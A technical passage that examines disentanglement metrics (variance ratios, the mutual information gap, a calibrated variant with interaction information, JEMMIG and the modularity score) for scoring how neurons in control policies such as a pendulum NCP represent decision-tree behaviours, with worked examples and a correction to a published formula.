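Kim and Mnih designed this score to replace an earlier one by Higgins and colleagues, which gave 100% to a model that ignored the orientation of the shapes in its images. Kim and Mnih's score is still used, for example in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026). *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reverses the design by varying one factor while holding the rest fixed, and reports that the results agree better with human inspection of the models.

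Unlike Wang and colleagues, Kim and Mnih use the variance only to choose a dimension. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) shows that their metric can therefore give a perfect score to a code in which every dimension mixes three independent factors of equal variance. The first dimension of this code, for instance, is 0.5f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.5f₃.

The variances explain the result, though this calculation is not theirs. When f₁ is fixed, the first dimension keeps (0.4² + 0.5²)/(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.5²) = 62% of its variance, and the other two keep about 76%. The first dimension keeps the least, so it is chosen correctly every time, even though most of its variation comes from other factors. Reporting the variance itself, as Wang and colleagues do, would reveal the mixing.

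### Dividing by the total variance

Kim and Mnih's second step suggests a remedy for several of these faults. Dividing a response by its standard deviation divides its variance by the total variance, so what remains in a batch is the share of a dimension's variation that persists while the factor is fixed. For a policy neuron, the corresponding ratio is

r = Σₖ pₖ Varₖ / Var,

where pₖ is the share of time steps on path k, Varₖ is the variance on that path, and Var is the neuron's variance over all time steps. A ratio of 0 means that the response is steady within every path. A ratio of 1 means that knowing the path does not help to predict the response. This is also the share of the response's variation that its regression tree leaves unexplained, so it would provide the check on the trees that path accuracy and logic conflict do not.

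In the worked example, neuron 1's time-weighted variance within paths is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.022, and the total variance of its binned responses is 0.1084. The ratio of the two is 0.20. For neuron 2, the ratio is 0.016/0.0736 = 0.22. Neuron 2 has the lower variance within paths, but neuron 1 has the slightly lower ratio because its mean response differs more between paths, relative to the variation within them.

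Ridgeway and Mozer used a closely related quantity, the F statistic, to train networks. It compares, on a single dimension, the variation between two classes with the variation within them, and a high value means the classes are well separated. When the ratio r is 0.2, the variation between paths is (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 times the variation within them.

The ratio doesn't depend on the neuron's range, so a single outlier has little effect unless it is enormous. The noise neuron and the neuron with rare peaks both get a ratio of 1, the worst possible value, because their trees don't split. Each path is weighted by its number of time steps, so rare paths have little influence.

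The ratio is still undefined for a constant neuron, because it is 0/0. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) describes how the software library released by Locatello and colleagues rejects dimensions whose variance is below 0.05 before it computes Kim and Mnih's score. That threshold would be too strict for many policy neurons. A tanh neuron can output anything between −1 and 1, but if its responses were spread evenly over an interval narrower than 0.77, its variance would be below 0.05 and the library would discard it. The cut-off would need to be much lower, and the same for every architecture.

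Larger trees still have an advantage, because an additional split can never raise the ratio on the data used to fit the tree. For an evenly spread response cut into m equal intervals, the ratio is 1/m², or 0.04 for five paths. Fitting the trees on some rollouts and computing the ratio on others would expose splits that only fit noise. But cutting a smooth response into more pieces would still lower the ratio, so a fair comparison also needs trees of equal size.

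Finally, the ratio does not measure whether two behaviours share a response. The neuron that responds equally weakly on either side of upright also gets a perfect ratio of 0 if its response is steady on all three paths.

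## Estimating mutual information when behaviours overlap

The mutual information gap and the modularity score both use a table of the mutual information between each neuron and each behaviour in the pool. For the pendulum NCP, with four command neurons and 15 paths, the table has 60 entries. Their true values are unknown and have to be estimated from recorded time steps.

### From responses to bits

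The usual method is to divide each neuron's responses into bins, count how often each bin occurs with each behaviour, and apply the entropy formula to the resulting proportions. The table below shows invented counts from 100 time steps of a wheeled robot that drives forward fast, drives forward slowly or stands still. The example uses only two bins to keep the arithmetic short.

| Behaviour | Low response | High response | Total |
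|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fast | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Forward slow | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Standing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

"Forward fast" is true at 40% of the time steps, so its entropy is 0.97 bits. Of the 56 steps with a low response, 4 are fast, which leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty. Of the 44 steps with a high response, 36 are fast, which leaves 0.68 bits. The weighted average is 0.56 × 0.37 + 0.44 × 0.68 = 0.51 bits, so the neuron carries 0.97 − 0.51 = 0.46 bits about "forward fast". The same calculation gives 0.12 bits for "forward slow".

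Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, considered their mutual information gap limited only by how well one can estimate mutual information. This was easier for their image models, which output a probability distribution for each dimension of the code that the estimate can use directly. A policy neuron outputs a single number at each time step, so researchers bin these numbers instead.

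Locatello and colleagues used 20 bins and 10,000 data points for both information scores, and 20 bins remains a common choice. *GDLAM* (2026), which describes a model that learns robot actions, calls this number standard. Wang and colleagues list their settings but not the number of bins.

### How binning and limited data distort the estimate

Bins that are too wide lose information. The neuron that outputs 2A + B has four levels, which encode both A and B completely. If levels 0 and 1 share one bin and levels 2 and 3 share another, the neuron appears to carry no information about B. Outliers have the same effect when bins are of equal width, because they stretch the range and widen every bin. *GDLAM* avoids this by using bins that each hold the same number of data points.

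Narrow bins cause the opposite error. Suppose a neuron's response has nothing to do with a behaviour. The true mutual information is 0, but by chance the behaviour will be slightly more common in some bins than in others, and the formula counts every such difference as information. The estimate cannot fall below 0, so here chance can only push it up. For a behaviour that is either true or false, a standard statistical approximation puts the average error at

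(B − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where B is the number of bins and N is the number of independent observations. With 20 bins and 10,000 observations, this is 0.0014 bits. Every path in a tree that splits covers between 10% and 90% of the time steps and so has an entropy of at least 0.47 bits, which makes the error negligible.

Time steps are not independent observations, because a pendulum's angle and velocity change little from one step to the next. If the response bin and the behaviour both stayed the same for 20 steps at a time, 10,000 steps would contain only 500 independent observations. The error would then be 0.027 bits, or 6% of the entropy of a behaviour that covers a tenth of the steps. If a whole rollout of 100 steps counted as one observation, the error would be well over 0.1 bits.

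*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) used 20 bins and 5,000 samples in its tests on images, and found that changing either number made little difference. This may not hold for a policy network, because the image samples were generated independently and a rollout of the same length contains less information. Averaging over several training runs, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't remove the estimation error, because the error tends to have the same sign in every run.

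One correction is to subtract the expected error, using a realistic value for N. Another is to pair the responses from one rollout with the behaviour labels from a different rollout, estimate the mutual information again, and subtract the result from the original estimate. One rollout cannot influence another, so this second estimate is mostly error. The pairing keeps the slow changes in both series, which shuffling individual time steps would destroy. If all the rollouts follow a similar course, the labels also need shifting in time, because otherwise the responses and labels share real information about how far the rollout has progressed. Wang and colleagues describe no correction of this kind.

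Comparisons between networks are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) used two estimators, one based on distances between neighbouring data points and one that trains a neural network. They gave different values but ranked the models consistently. A fair ranking of policies would also require the same binning and similar amounts of independent data for every architecture.

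### Information that comes from overlap

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information can mislead when behaviours depend on each other. Suppose a neuron's response is high whenever the robot drives fast and low otherwise, so it detects "forward fast" perfectly. A high response rules out "forward slow", and a low response raises its probability from 40% to 40/60, or 67%. The neuron therefore carries 0.42 bits about "forward slow", which is 43% of that behaviour's entropy, and would appear to partly encode "forward slow" as well.

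The two behaviours never occur together, like two paths of one tree, so "overlap" here means statistical dependence, where knowing whether one is true changes the probability of the other. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement does not allow for correlated factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

Wang and colleagues correct for the dependence with interaction information, a quantity that involves three variables. Let z be a neuron's response, P the behaviour in question, and Q the behaviour about which z carries the most information. Then

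I(z;P;Q) = I(z;P) − I(z;P|Q).

The last term is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that z adds about P for someone who already knows Q. Interaction information is positive when Q already supplies some of what z reveals about P. It is negative when knowing Q makes z more informative about P. Some authors define it with the opposite sign, but Wang and colleagues' proof uses this one, and the correction depends on it. Subtracting the interaction information from the original entry gives

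I(z;P) − I(z;P;Q) = I(z;P) − [I(z;P) − I(z;P|Q)] = I(z;P|Q).

The calibrated entry is the information about P that z provides beyond what Q provides. For the ideal detector, Q is "forward fast". Someone who knows whether the robot is driving forward fast learns nothing more about P from the neuron, so the calibrated entry for "forward slow" is 0, as it should be.

The neuron in the table also matches "forward fast" best, but it is less clean. When the robot is driving fast, it is not driving slowly, so the neuron's response in those 40 steps adds no information about "forward slow". The other 60 steps consist of 40 slow ones and 20 standing ones, and the response is high at 8 of the slow steps and none of the standing ones. Within those 60 steps, the neuron carries 0.085 bits about "forward slow", which averages 0.05 bits over all 100. Of the original 0.12 bits, 0.07 came from the overlap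 and 0.05 from the neuron's occasional high response to slow driving.

### What conditioning on one behaviour leaves in

The correction works well for trees with two paths. Command neuron 0 of the pendulum NCP has the paths θ̇ ≤ 0.33 and θ̇ > 0.33. If one path is the neuron's best match, knowing whether it is active determines whether the other is, so the other path's calibrated entry is 0. By the same reasoning, a neuron's calibrated entry for its own best match is always 0.

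The correction removes less information in larger trees. Suppose a neuron has five equally common paths and gives a different steady response on each. It carries 0.72 bits about each path. When Q is false, any of the other four paths could be true, so conditioning on Q only reduces each of their entries to 0.65 bits. This is a reduction of about a tenth, even though all five paths describe the response of one neuron.

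*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) similarly reports that none of the existing metrics tested detected the redundancy when one factor was a function of two others. In a tree with five paths, the fifth is redundant in the same way, because it is true exactly when the other four are false, and comparing behaviours in pairs cannot reveal this.

### The bound used in practice

Wang and colleagues do not compute I(z;P|Q). They argue that it requires the distribution of Q for a given response z, which they describe as normally inaccessible. Instead they use a lower bound:

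I(z;P|Q) ≥ max(0, I(z;P) − I(P;Q)).

To prove it, consider how much z and Q together reveal about P. Someone could learn Q first and then z, or z first and then Q, and the total must be the same:

I(P;Q) + I(z;P|Q) = I(z;P) + I(P;Q|z).

Rearranging gives

I(z;P|Q) = I(z;P) − I(P;Q) + I(P;Q|z).

Mutual information, conditional or not, is never negative. The left-hand side is therefore at least 0, and dropping I(P;Q|z) cannot increase the right-hand side. Together these facts give the bound. Wang and colleagues reach the same result by writing each term as a difference of entropies.

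The dropped term is the information Q adds about P once z is known. If the response determines Q, this term is 0 and the bound is exact, as for the ideal detector and the neuron with five steady responses. If the response leaves Q uncertain, the bound can be too low. For the neuron in the table, it gives max(0, 0.12 − 0.42) = 0, but the exact value is 0.05 bits.

Both scores subtract the calibrated entries, so replacing these entries with a lower bound can only raise the gap and the modularity score or leave them unchanged. The bound also never exceeds the original entry I(z;P), so correcting with it cannot lower a score below its uncorrected value. Correcting with the exact term, I(z;P|Q), could do so because it is sometimes larger than I(z;P).

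The bound is probably unnecessary. The rollouts record the response and the state at every time step, and the state determines whether P and Q are true. With 20 bins, the exact calculation needs a table of 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 counts, and 10,000 time steps would supply an average of 125 per cell. Conditioning on Q roughly doubles the upward error, to 0.0027 bits for 10,000 independent observations. If the data change slowly, there are fewer independent observations and the error is larger, about 0.055 bits for 500. The bound makes scores too high and this error makes them too low, so reporting both versions would show how much the results depend on the choice.

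### A neuron for "exactly one of A and B"

The bound can miss an entire bit. Suppose a neuron computes the exclusive or of two independent behaviours from the earlier table of codes, A (right of upright) and B (turning clockwise). It outputs 1 when exactly one of them is true, and 0 otherwise.

| Right of upright (A) | Clockwise (B) | Response z | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | falling |
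| no | yes | 1 | rising |
| yes | no | 1 | rising |
| yes | yes | 0 | falling |

A is true in half the cases whether z is 0 or 1, so I(z;A) = 0. A and B are independent, so I(A;B) = 0. But B and z together determine A, so I(z;A|B) is 1 bit and the interaction information is −1 bit. The bound is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0, which is 1 bit too low. This is the largest shortfall possible for a true-or-false behaviour, because its entropy is at most 1 bit.

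This calculation assumes that the pool contains only A and B. If the neuron's own tree had one path for each row of the table, the neuron would carry 0.31 bits about each path, and one of those paths would become Q. The exact calibrated entry for A would then be 0.19 bits. The bound would still be 0, because it cannot exceed I(z;A).

A calibrated entry of 1 bit would also penalise this neuron unfairly. The neuron detects a single, easily named behaviour, the pendulum rising towards upright. But "rising", like the "or" formula from the lunar landing game, fits no single decision path, so the neuron appears to mix two behaviours. The bound does not penalise the neuron, but it gives 0 to a neuron whose response is pure noise, so it does not show that this neuron detects a single behaviour either.

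*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes the opposite case, in which one neuron represents a factor and two others jointly encode the same factor through exclusive or. Almost all existing metrics would treat the pair as not representing the factor, and may therefore give a high score. Calibration doesn't help, because it still uses one neuron at a time.

### Other ways to handle dependent factors

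*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found no clear trend in standard scores as the correlation between two factors became stronger. Averaging over all the factors can hide a problem that affects only two of them. Even when the comparison covered only the two correlated factors, DCI was the only score that tracked the mixing between them. Computing DCI involves training a model to predict each factor and examining which dimensions of the code the model relies on.

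Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, change the denominator of the mutual information gap from H(P) to H(P|Q), the uncertainty about P that remains once Q is known. They do this because, if one neuron encodes P perfectly and the runner-up encodes Q perfectly, the difference between their information about P cannot exceed H(P|Q).

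Suppose the robot has an ideal neuron for "forward fast" and another for "forward slow". The two neurons' mutual information with "forward slow" differs by 0.97 − 0.42 = 0.55 bits, so the original gap is 0.55/0.97 = 0.57. The revised gap divides the same difference by H(P|Q), which is also 0.55 bits, and so equals 1. Wang and colleagues' correction also gives 1. Watcharasupat and Lerch's example uses musical notes, whose brightness and depth of tone are strongly correlated. The original gap was around 0.01, even though rank correlations showed that the model had successfully encoded both attributes.

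Dividing by H(P|Q) creates new problems. If P and Q are the two paths of one tree, H(P|Q) is 0 and the score is undefined. The score can also exceed 1. Watcharasupat and Lerch attribute this to the entropy of continuous variables, which can be negative, but it can happen with binned data too. If the neuron meant for "forward slow" were pure noise, the score for "forward fast" would improve to 0.97/0.55 = 1.76.

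Almudévar and Ortega start from a condition close to Wang and colleagues' calibrated entry. Once the factor that a neuron represents is known, its response should reveal nothing about all the other factors taken together. Considering them together matters, because it covers combinations that pairwise comparisons miss. To score a code, they use two ratios:

- **Minimality:** I(z;P)/H(z), the share of the neuron's information that concerns P.
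- **Sufficiency:** I(z;P)/H(P), the share of P's entropy that the neuron accounts for.

They take the highest minimality for each neuron and the highest sufficiency for each factor, then average both measures over the code. The ideal detector of "forward fast" has a minimality of 1, even though it carries 0.42 bits of information about "forward slow". The exclusive-or neuron has a minimality of 0 with respect to each of A and B, so this ratio detects a case that the bound misses.

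In a test with four constructed factors, both ratios reached 1 for perfectly separated codes, however strongly the factors depended on each other. The uncorrected mutual information gap and modularity score never reached their maximum when the dependence was strongest. Almudévar and Ortega also tested 36 image models on each of three data sets. As dependence increased, sufficiency still predicted well how accurately a classifier could recover the factors, while the other metrics became much less reliable.

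Minimality would be hard to apply to decision paths. A path has at most 1 bit of entropy, but a response spread evenly over 20 bins has log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, so its minimality could not exceed 0.23, however closely it followed the path. Treating each tree as one factor, whose value is the path currently true, would reduce this problem. The neuron with five steady responses would then have a minimality of 1 instead of 0.31, and the dependence between paths of the same tree would disappear.

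Researchers disagree about what a score should do as factors become more dependent. Almudévar and Ortega argue that it should rise if the neurons keep mixing the factors in the same proportions, because a neuron that mixes two nearly identical factors carries almost no information beyond either one. *Who Guards the Guardians?* treats any change in the score with correlation as spurious, and criticises existing metrics for confusing how well factors predict each other with how well a code separates them. Almudévar and Ortega's view seems reasonable for describing what a policy does in its usual rollouts, but the mixing matters if a disturbance separates behaviours that normally occur together.

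Another approach removes the dependence from the data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains models on correlated data but scores them on uncorrelated test sets. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) addresses the problem during training, by making the parts of a code independent of each other once the attribute in question is known. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) works with factors that depend on a shared context and uses the interventional robustness score, which measures how stable the representation stays when one factor is held fixed and the others change. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, minimality consistently agreed with this score, whereas most other metrics had weak or negative correlations with it.

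Such interventions are possible for a policy in a simulator. An engineer could make angle and velocity independent by placing the pendulum at every combination of the two, then record how the fully connected network responds. Recurrent networks would also need a realistic internal state at each point. But no choice of test data can make "forward fast" independent of "forward slow", or one path of a tree independent of the others, because they are mutually exclusive by definition.

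## The mutual information gap: whether one neuron stands out for each behaviour

The mutual information gap (MIG) turns the table of neurons and behaviours into a single number. For each behaviour, it takes the highest entry, which belongs to the leading neuron, and subtracts the second highest, which belongs to the runner-up. It then divides the difference by the behaviour's entropy and averages the results over all K behaviours:

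MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z\*;Pₖ) − maxⱼ I(zⱼ;Pₖ)] / H(Pₖ)

Here z\* is the leading neuron for behaviour Pₖ, and j runs over all the other neurons. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues note that one could average the leading neuron's share of each factor's entropy. They subtract the runner-up's share to penalise two kinds of code. The first is a rotated code, in which every neuron carries a fair amount of information about two or more factors, as with A + B and A − B. The second is a duplicated code, in which several neurons carry the same factor. Chen and colleagues consider the duplicates unnecessary if one neuron already represents the factor reliably.

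### A small table, scored by hand

The table gives invented values in bits for three neurons and three independent behaviours of the pendulum. Behaviours A and B are each true half the time, and C is true a quarter of the time.

| | A: right of upright | B: turning clockwise | C: turning fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
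| Entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Highest minus second highest | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Divided by entropy | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The average of the last row is 0.45. Behaviour C lowers this average because neurons 2 and 3 carry almost equal amounts of information about C.

The score subtracts entries only within a column, so it doesn't detect that neuron 1 carries both A and B. It measures compactness (whether each behaviour has one neuron), not modularity (whether each neuron has one behaviour). Even the code z₁ = 2A + B with a silent second neuron has a perfect gap of 1, although one neuron carries both behaviours.

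Sepliarskaia and colleagues make the same distinction with a data set of rectangles of length x and width y. A code with the four dimensions x, x², y and y³ is modular but not compact, and its gap is 0 because x² determines a positive length as exactly as x does. Any one-dimensional code counts as compact, even if it mixes length and width. Of the five metrics they examine, they find only MIG reliably high for compact codes and reliably low for others. However, they consider one dimension at a time, so they miss the case in which two further neurons jointly encode a factor through exclusive or.

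They also show that mutual information captures nonlinear relationships that simpler measures can miss. A similar score called SAP measures how well each dimension predicts a factor linearly, so it gives only 0.32 to a code whose two dimensions are the fifteenth powers of two factors, although each dimension determines its factor exactly. This distortion doesn't change the true mutual information, but it does change a binned estimate. If the factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 86% of the fifteenth powers lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and would fall into two of 20 equal-width bins.

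### The calibrated version and its missing bracket

Wang and colleagues correct the runner-up's information for overlap between behaviours. Let Qⱼ be the behaviour about which neuron j carries the most information. For each behaviour P, the part of their formula that precedes division by the entropy reads:

I(z\*;P) − maxⱼ I(zⱼ;P) − I(zⱼ;P;Qⱼ)

The last term lies outside the maximum, so nothing specifies which neuron j it refers to. The sign is also wrong for a correction. Suppose the leading neuron carries 0.9 bits about P, the runner-up carries 0.4, and 0.3 of those 0.4 bits come from overlap. The printed formula gives 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2 bits, which penalises the network for the overlap. The formula needs a bracket:

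I(z\*;P) − maxⱼ [I(zⱼ;P) − I(zⱼ;P;Qⱼ)]

This gives 0.9 − (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.8 bits. The appendix repeats the formula without the bracket, but its lemma treats the difference inside the bracket as one quantity, so the bracket is clearly intended. The calculations below replace that quantity with its lower bound, max(0, I(zⱼ;P) − I(P;Qⱼ)), as Wang and colleagues did.

With the bracket, the maximum comes after the correction. The neuron whose information is subtracted may therefore not be the second most informative one.

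### What calibration changes

The correction's effect depends on which behaviour the runner-up matches best. In the table, neuron 3 best matches C. A neuron's calibrated entry for its best match is always 0, so the correction removes all of neuron 3's 0.40 bits, however closely neuron 3 duplicates neuron 2.

Neuron 1 is now the runner-up for C. Its best behaviour is A, which is independent of C, so its 0.05 bits remain. The gap for C rises from 0.05 to 0.40 bits, or from 0.06 to 0.49 after dividing by the entropy. The gaps for A and B don't change, because their runner-up is neuron 2, whose best behaviour is C. Calibration therefore raises the score from 0.45 to 0.60 entirely by ignoring a near-duplicate neuron, even though no behaviours in this example overlap.

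The calibrated gap therefore no longer guards against the second of Chen and colleagues' two cases. It still penalises a runner-up that carries the behaviour in addition to a different behaviour that it carries better, though the penalty is smaller if the two behaviours overlap. The score is thus sensitive to some mixing, but only in neurons other than the leading one, because the formula subtracts nothing for whatever else the leading neuron carries.

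Wang and colleagues write that a neuron correlated with several factors will have a lower MIG than one correlated with a single factor. This holds if another neuron carries more information about the extra factor. Suppose neuron 1 carries all the information about factor A, and neuron 2 carries all the information about factor B. If neuron 2 also carries 0.3 bits about A, the score for A falls from 1 to 0.7 and the average falls to 0.85.

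A high mutual information gap can't show that each neuron encodes only one behaviour, because a mixed neuron can lead on both factors. Suppose neuron 1 in the table lost all its information about B and kept everything else. It would be a much purer detector of A, but the score would fall. Neuron 2 would then lead for B, with 0.10 bits against neuron 3's 0.02, and the gap for B would fall from 0.60 to 0.08. The original score would drop from 0.45 to 0.28 and the calibrated score from 0.60 to 0.42. Some drop is fair, since the network would now hardly encode B.

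### Duplicate neurons on HalfCheetah

The printed trees suggest that a policy can contain such duplicates. In the NCP for HalfCheetah, the trees for command neurons 0 and 1 each have a single split on the angle of the back foot, one at −0.05 and the other at −0.04. Neurons 5 and 6 also split on this angle, at −0.02 and −0.06. Two neurons whose average responses change at nearly the same angle probably carry much of the same information, though similar splits don't prove that the responses are similar.

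Neurons 0 and 1 add four paths to the pool: two near-copies each of one path and its opposite. If both neurons carry about 0.7 bits on each path, the original gap is close to 0 for all four. Calibration removes this penalty even though the two thresholds differ slightly. Suppose the angle is at or below −0.05 half the time and between −0.05 and −0.04 at 1% of the time steps. The paths "at or below −0.05" and "at or below −0.04" then share 0.93 bits. For the path at −0.05, neuron 1 is the runner-up, and its own best behaviour is presumably the path at −0.04. Subtracting the shared 0.93 bits from neuron 1's 0.7 bits gives a negative value, which the bound replaces with 0. The four gaps therefore rise to about 0.7 unless another neuron becomes the runner-up.

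This network's pool has 39 paths. If calibration raised the gap by only 0.3 for each of these four, the average would rise by 4 × 0.3/39 = 0.03, about the size of the NCP's lead over the next architecture on this task. The other architectures may have duplicates too, and the published lead is an average over five training runs, so this doesn't show that the lead is an artefact. Reporting the gap with and without calibration would show whether it is.

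One could defend the change, since Ridgeway and Mozer don't treat redundancy as a fault. But the correction forgives redundancy unevenly. Take two identical neurons with m equally common paths and a different steady response on each. They carry the same amount about every path, so a tiny difference decides which path counts as their best. That path gets full marks, and the others gain only as much as they overlap with it. The original gap is 0 for any m, whereas the calibrated gap is:

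| Paths per tree | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated gap for two identical neurons | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

An architecture with small trees thus loses less for the same redundancy, and the NCP has the smallest trees on the pendulum and on HalfCheetah. Wang and colleagues' robustness check is consistent with this effect. When they raised the minimum leaf size on the pendulum from 1% to 20% of the data, the gap stayed at about 0.34 for the NCP but rose for the other five architectures. The fully connected network's gap rose from 0.28 to 0.38, overtaking the NCP's. Smaller trees may also raise the gap for other reasons, for example because a noisy neuron can identify two broad behaviours more reliably than eight narrow ones.

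### Ties for first place

If two neurons tie for the lead, the original score gives a gap of 0 whichever one counts as the leader. The calibrated score can depend heavily on that choice, because it corrects only the other neuron's information.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each carry 0.6 bits about behaviour P, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Neuron 1 carries no more than that about any other behaviour, while neuron 2 carries 0.8 bits about an independent behaviour Q. If neuron 1 counts as the leader for P, the correction keeps neuron 2's 0.6 bits and the gap is 0. If neuron 2 counts as the leader, the correction removes neuron 1's 0.6 bits and the gap is 0.6.

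A near tie has the same effect as an exact tie, which is rare with real data. If neuron 2's estimate moves from just below neuron 1's to just above it, the gap jumps from about 0 to about 0.6. An estimation error of a few hundredths of a bit can cause this, and slowly changing rollouts can easily produce an error that large. The jump is also in the wrong direction, because the score improves when the neuron that mixes two behaviours has the higher estimate.

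### Behaviours with little or no entropy

The empty path of an unsplit tree has a gap of 0/0, so an implementation can leave it out of the average or count it as 0 or 1. The choice has little effect for the driving NCP, which has one such path among its 33 printed paths and a reported score of 0.390. The other 32 paths average 0.402 if that score counts the empty path as 0, and 0.371 if it counts it as 1.

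Do and Tran (2019) warn in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* that dividing by entropy favours imbalanced factors, whose entropy is low but not zero. A gap of 0.2 bits counts as 0.2 for a behaviour that is true half the time, but as 0.43 for one that is true a tenth of the time. Leaving the gap in bits favours balanced behaviours instead, because the rarer behaviour could then contribute at most 0.47. Division seems the better choice if an engineer cares as much about rare behaviours as common ones, and the 10% minimum leaf size keeps it from favouring rare behaviours to an extreme degree.

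A gap near 0 is also ambiguous. When both neurons copy A, the gap is 0 for A because both carry it, and 0 for B because neither does. Printing the leading neuron's share beside the gap would distinguish these cases.

### When one runner-up decides

Only the two largest entries in each column affect the original gap. Suppose four neurons carry 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0 bits about one behaviour and 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 bits about another, and each behaviour has an entropy of 1 bit. Both gaps are 0.5, although the second behaviour is spread over twice as many neurons.

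An entropy over all the neurons would capture the difference. DCI's formula, applied to each neuron's share of a column's total, would give the two behaviours scores of 0.55 and 0.05. But Sepliarskaia and colleagues object that many small shares lower this score too much. In their example, a dimension with 80% of its weight on one factor and 2% on each of ten others scores only 0.6. Estimated mutual information is almost never exactly 0, so a large layer would have many small shares.

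The gap also depends on the number of neurons. Adding a neuron can raise a behaviour's original gap only if the new neuron has the highest mutual information with that behaviour, and it lowers the gap if the new neuron ranks second. On the pendulum, three neurons could rank second for each behaviour. In the 128-neuron layer of the Decision Transformer, 127 could, so a close second is more likely even if the top neuron is equally informative. If only one neuron in a policy is inspected, there is no second neuron, and if the missing value counts as 0, nothing is subtracted from the first neuron's mutual information.

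### Charging the leading neuron for what else it carries

Do and Tran note that a high gap shows that some dimension captures a factor, but that this dimension may capture other factors as well. They propose a score called JEMMIG, short for "joint entropy minus mutual information gap":

JEMMIG(P) = H(z\*,P) − I(z\*;P) + I(zⱼ;P)

Here zⱼ is the runner-up, and a lower score is better. H(z\*,P) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the response and the behaviour taken together. It consists of the information they share plus whatever remains uncertain about each once the other is known, so the formula is equivalent to

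JEMMIG(P) = H(z\*|P) + H(P|z\*) + I(zⱼ;P).

The first term is the variation in the leading neuron's response that the behaviour doesn't explain, so it penalises a neuron that also encodes other things. The second is the uncertainty about the behaviour that remains once the neuron's response is known. The third is a penalty for the information that the runner-up neuron carries about the same behaviour.

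The table shows all three scores for each of the four codes for A and B. Each score is an average over the two behaviours, assuming the pool contains nothing else.

| Responses | Original gap | Calibrated gap | JEMMIG (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = A, z₂ = B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z₁ = A, z₂ = A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z₁ = 2A + B, z₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ = A + B, z₂ = A − B | 0 | 0 or 0.25 | 2 |

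Only JEMMIG distinguishes the tidy code from the one in which a single neuron encodes both behaviours. The calibrated gap has two possible values for the last code because all the entries are tied, and its value depends on which of them come out slightly larger.

Carbonneau and colleagues recommend that a metric give its minimum score to a random or fully entangled code and its maximum to a perfectly disentangled one. JEMMIG can't exceed H(P) + log₂(number of bins), so dividing it by this limit and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. With 20 bins and a behaviour that is true half the time, the limit is 5.32 bits. The neuron that outputs 2A + B has a JEMMIG of 1 bit for each behaviour, so it scores 0.81 for each, which is high for a neuron that also fully encodes a second behaviour.

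A neuron with a graded response scores much worse. Suppose its response rises smoothly with one property of the pendulum, is spread evenly over the 20 bins, and falls in the upper ten exactly when A is true. The response's entropy is 4.32 bits, only 1 of which is information about A, so the neuron's JEMMIG is 3.32 and its rescaled score is 0.38. Like neuron-response variance, JEMMIG gives better scores to neurons that act as switches. It can't distinguish a second behaviour from harmless variation within the first, or from noise.

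Decision paths make this worse, because when a neuron has several paths and the score is calculated for one of them, information about the others counts as something else the neuron carries. A neuron with five equally common paths and five steady responses has a JEMMIG of 1.6 bits for each path, even if no other neuron carries any information. If the whole tree counted as one factor with five values, the neuron's JEMMIG would be 0. But then the neuron that outputs 2A + B would also get a perfect 0 if its tree had one leaf for each of its four levels, so the score would again fail to detect mixing, which is its purpose.

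A single total also hides which term caused a poor result. *p³VAE* (Thoreau, Risser and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that combines physics with machine learning to classify aerial images. It reports the joint entropy and the gap separately because they measure different properties and have different scales. Reporting them separately would suit policies too, since the joint entropy would show how much a neuron's response varies overall and the gap would show whether another neuron duplicates it.

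Sepliarskaia and colleagues go further and require both compactness and modularity. Their metric, 3CharM, tests whether each factor matches a separate dimension. Matching every factor is impossible for the pendulum NCP with its current factors, because its four neurons can match at most four of the 15 decision paths.

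## The modularity score: whether each neuron carries only one behaviour

The mutual information gap compares neurons for each behaviour, so it can miss a neuron that carries two behaviours. The modularity score compares behaviours for each neuron instead. Ridgeway and Mozer start from an ideal neuron, which has high mutual information with one factor and none with any other. They measure how far a real neuron departs from this ideal and subtract the result from 1:

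Mᵢ = 1 − Σₖ I(zᵢ;Pₖ)² / [(K − 1) × I(zᵢ;P\*)²]

Here P\* is the behaviour that neuron i carries the most information about, and k runs over the other K − 1 behaviours. A neuron scores 1 if it carries information about only one behaviour, and 0 if it carries the same amount about all of them. The layer's score is the average over its neurons.

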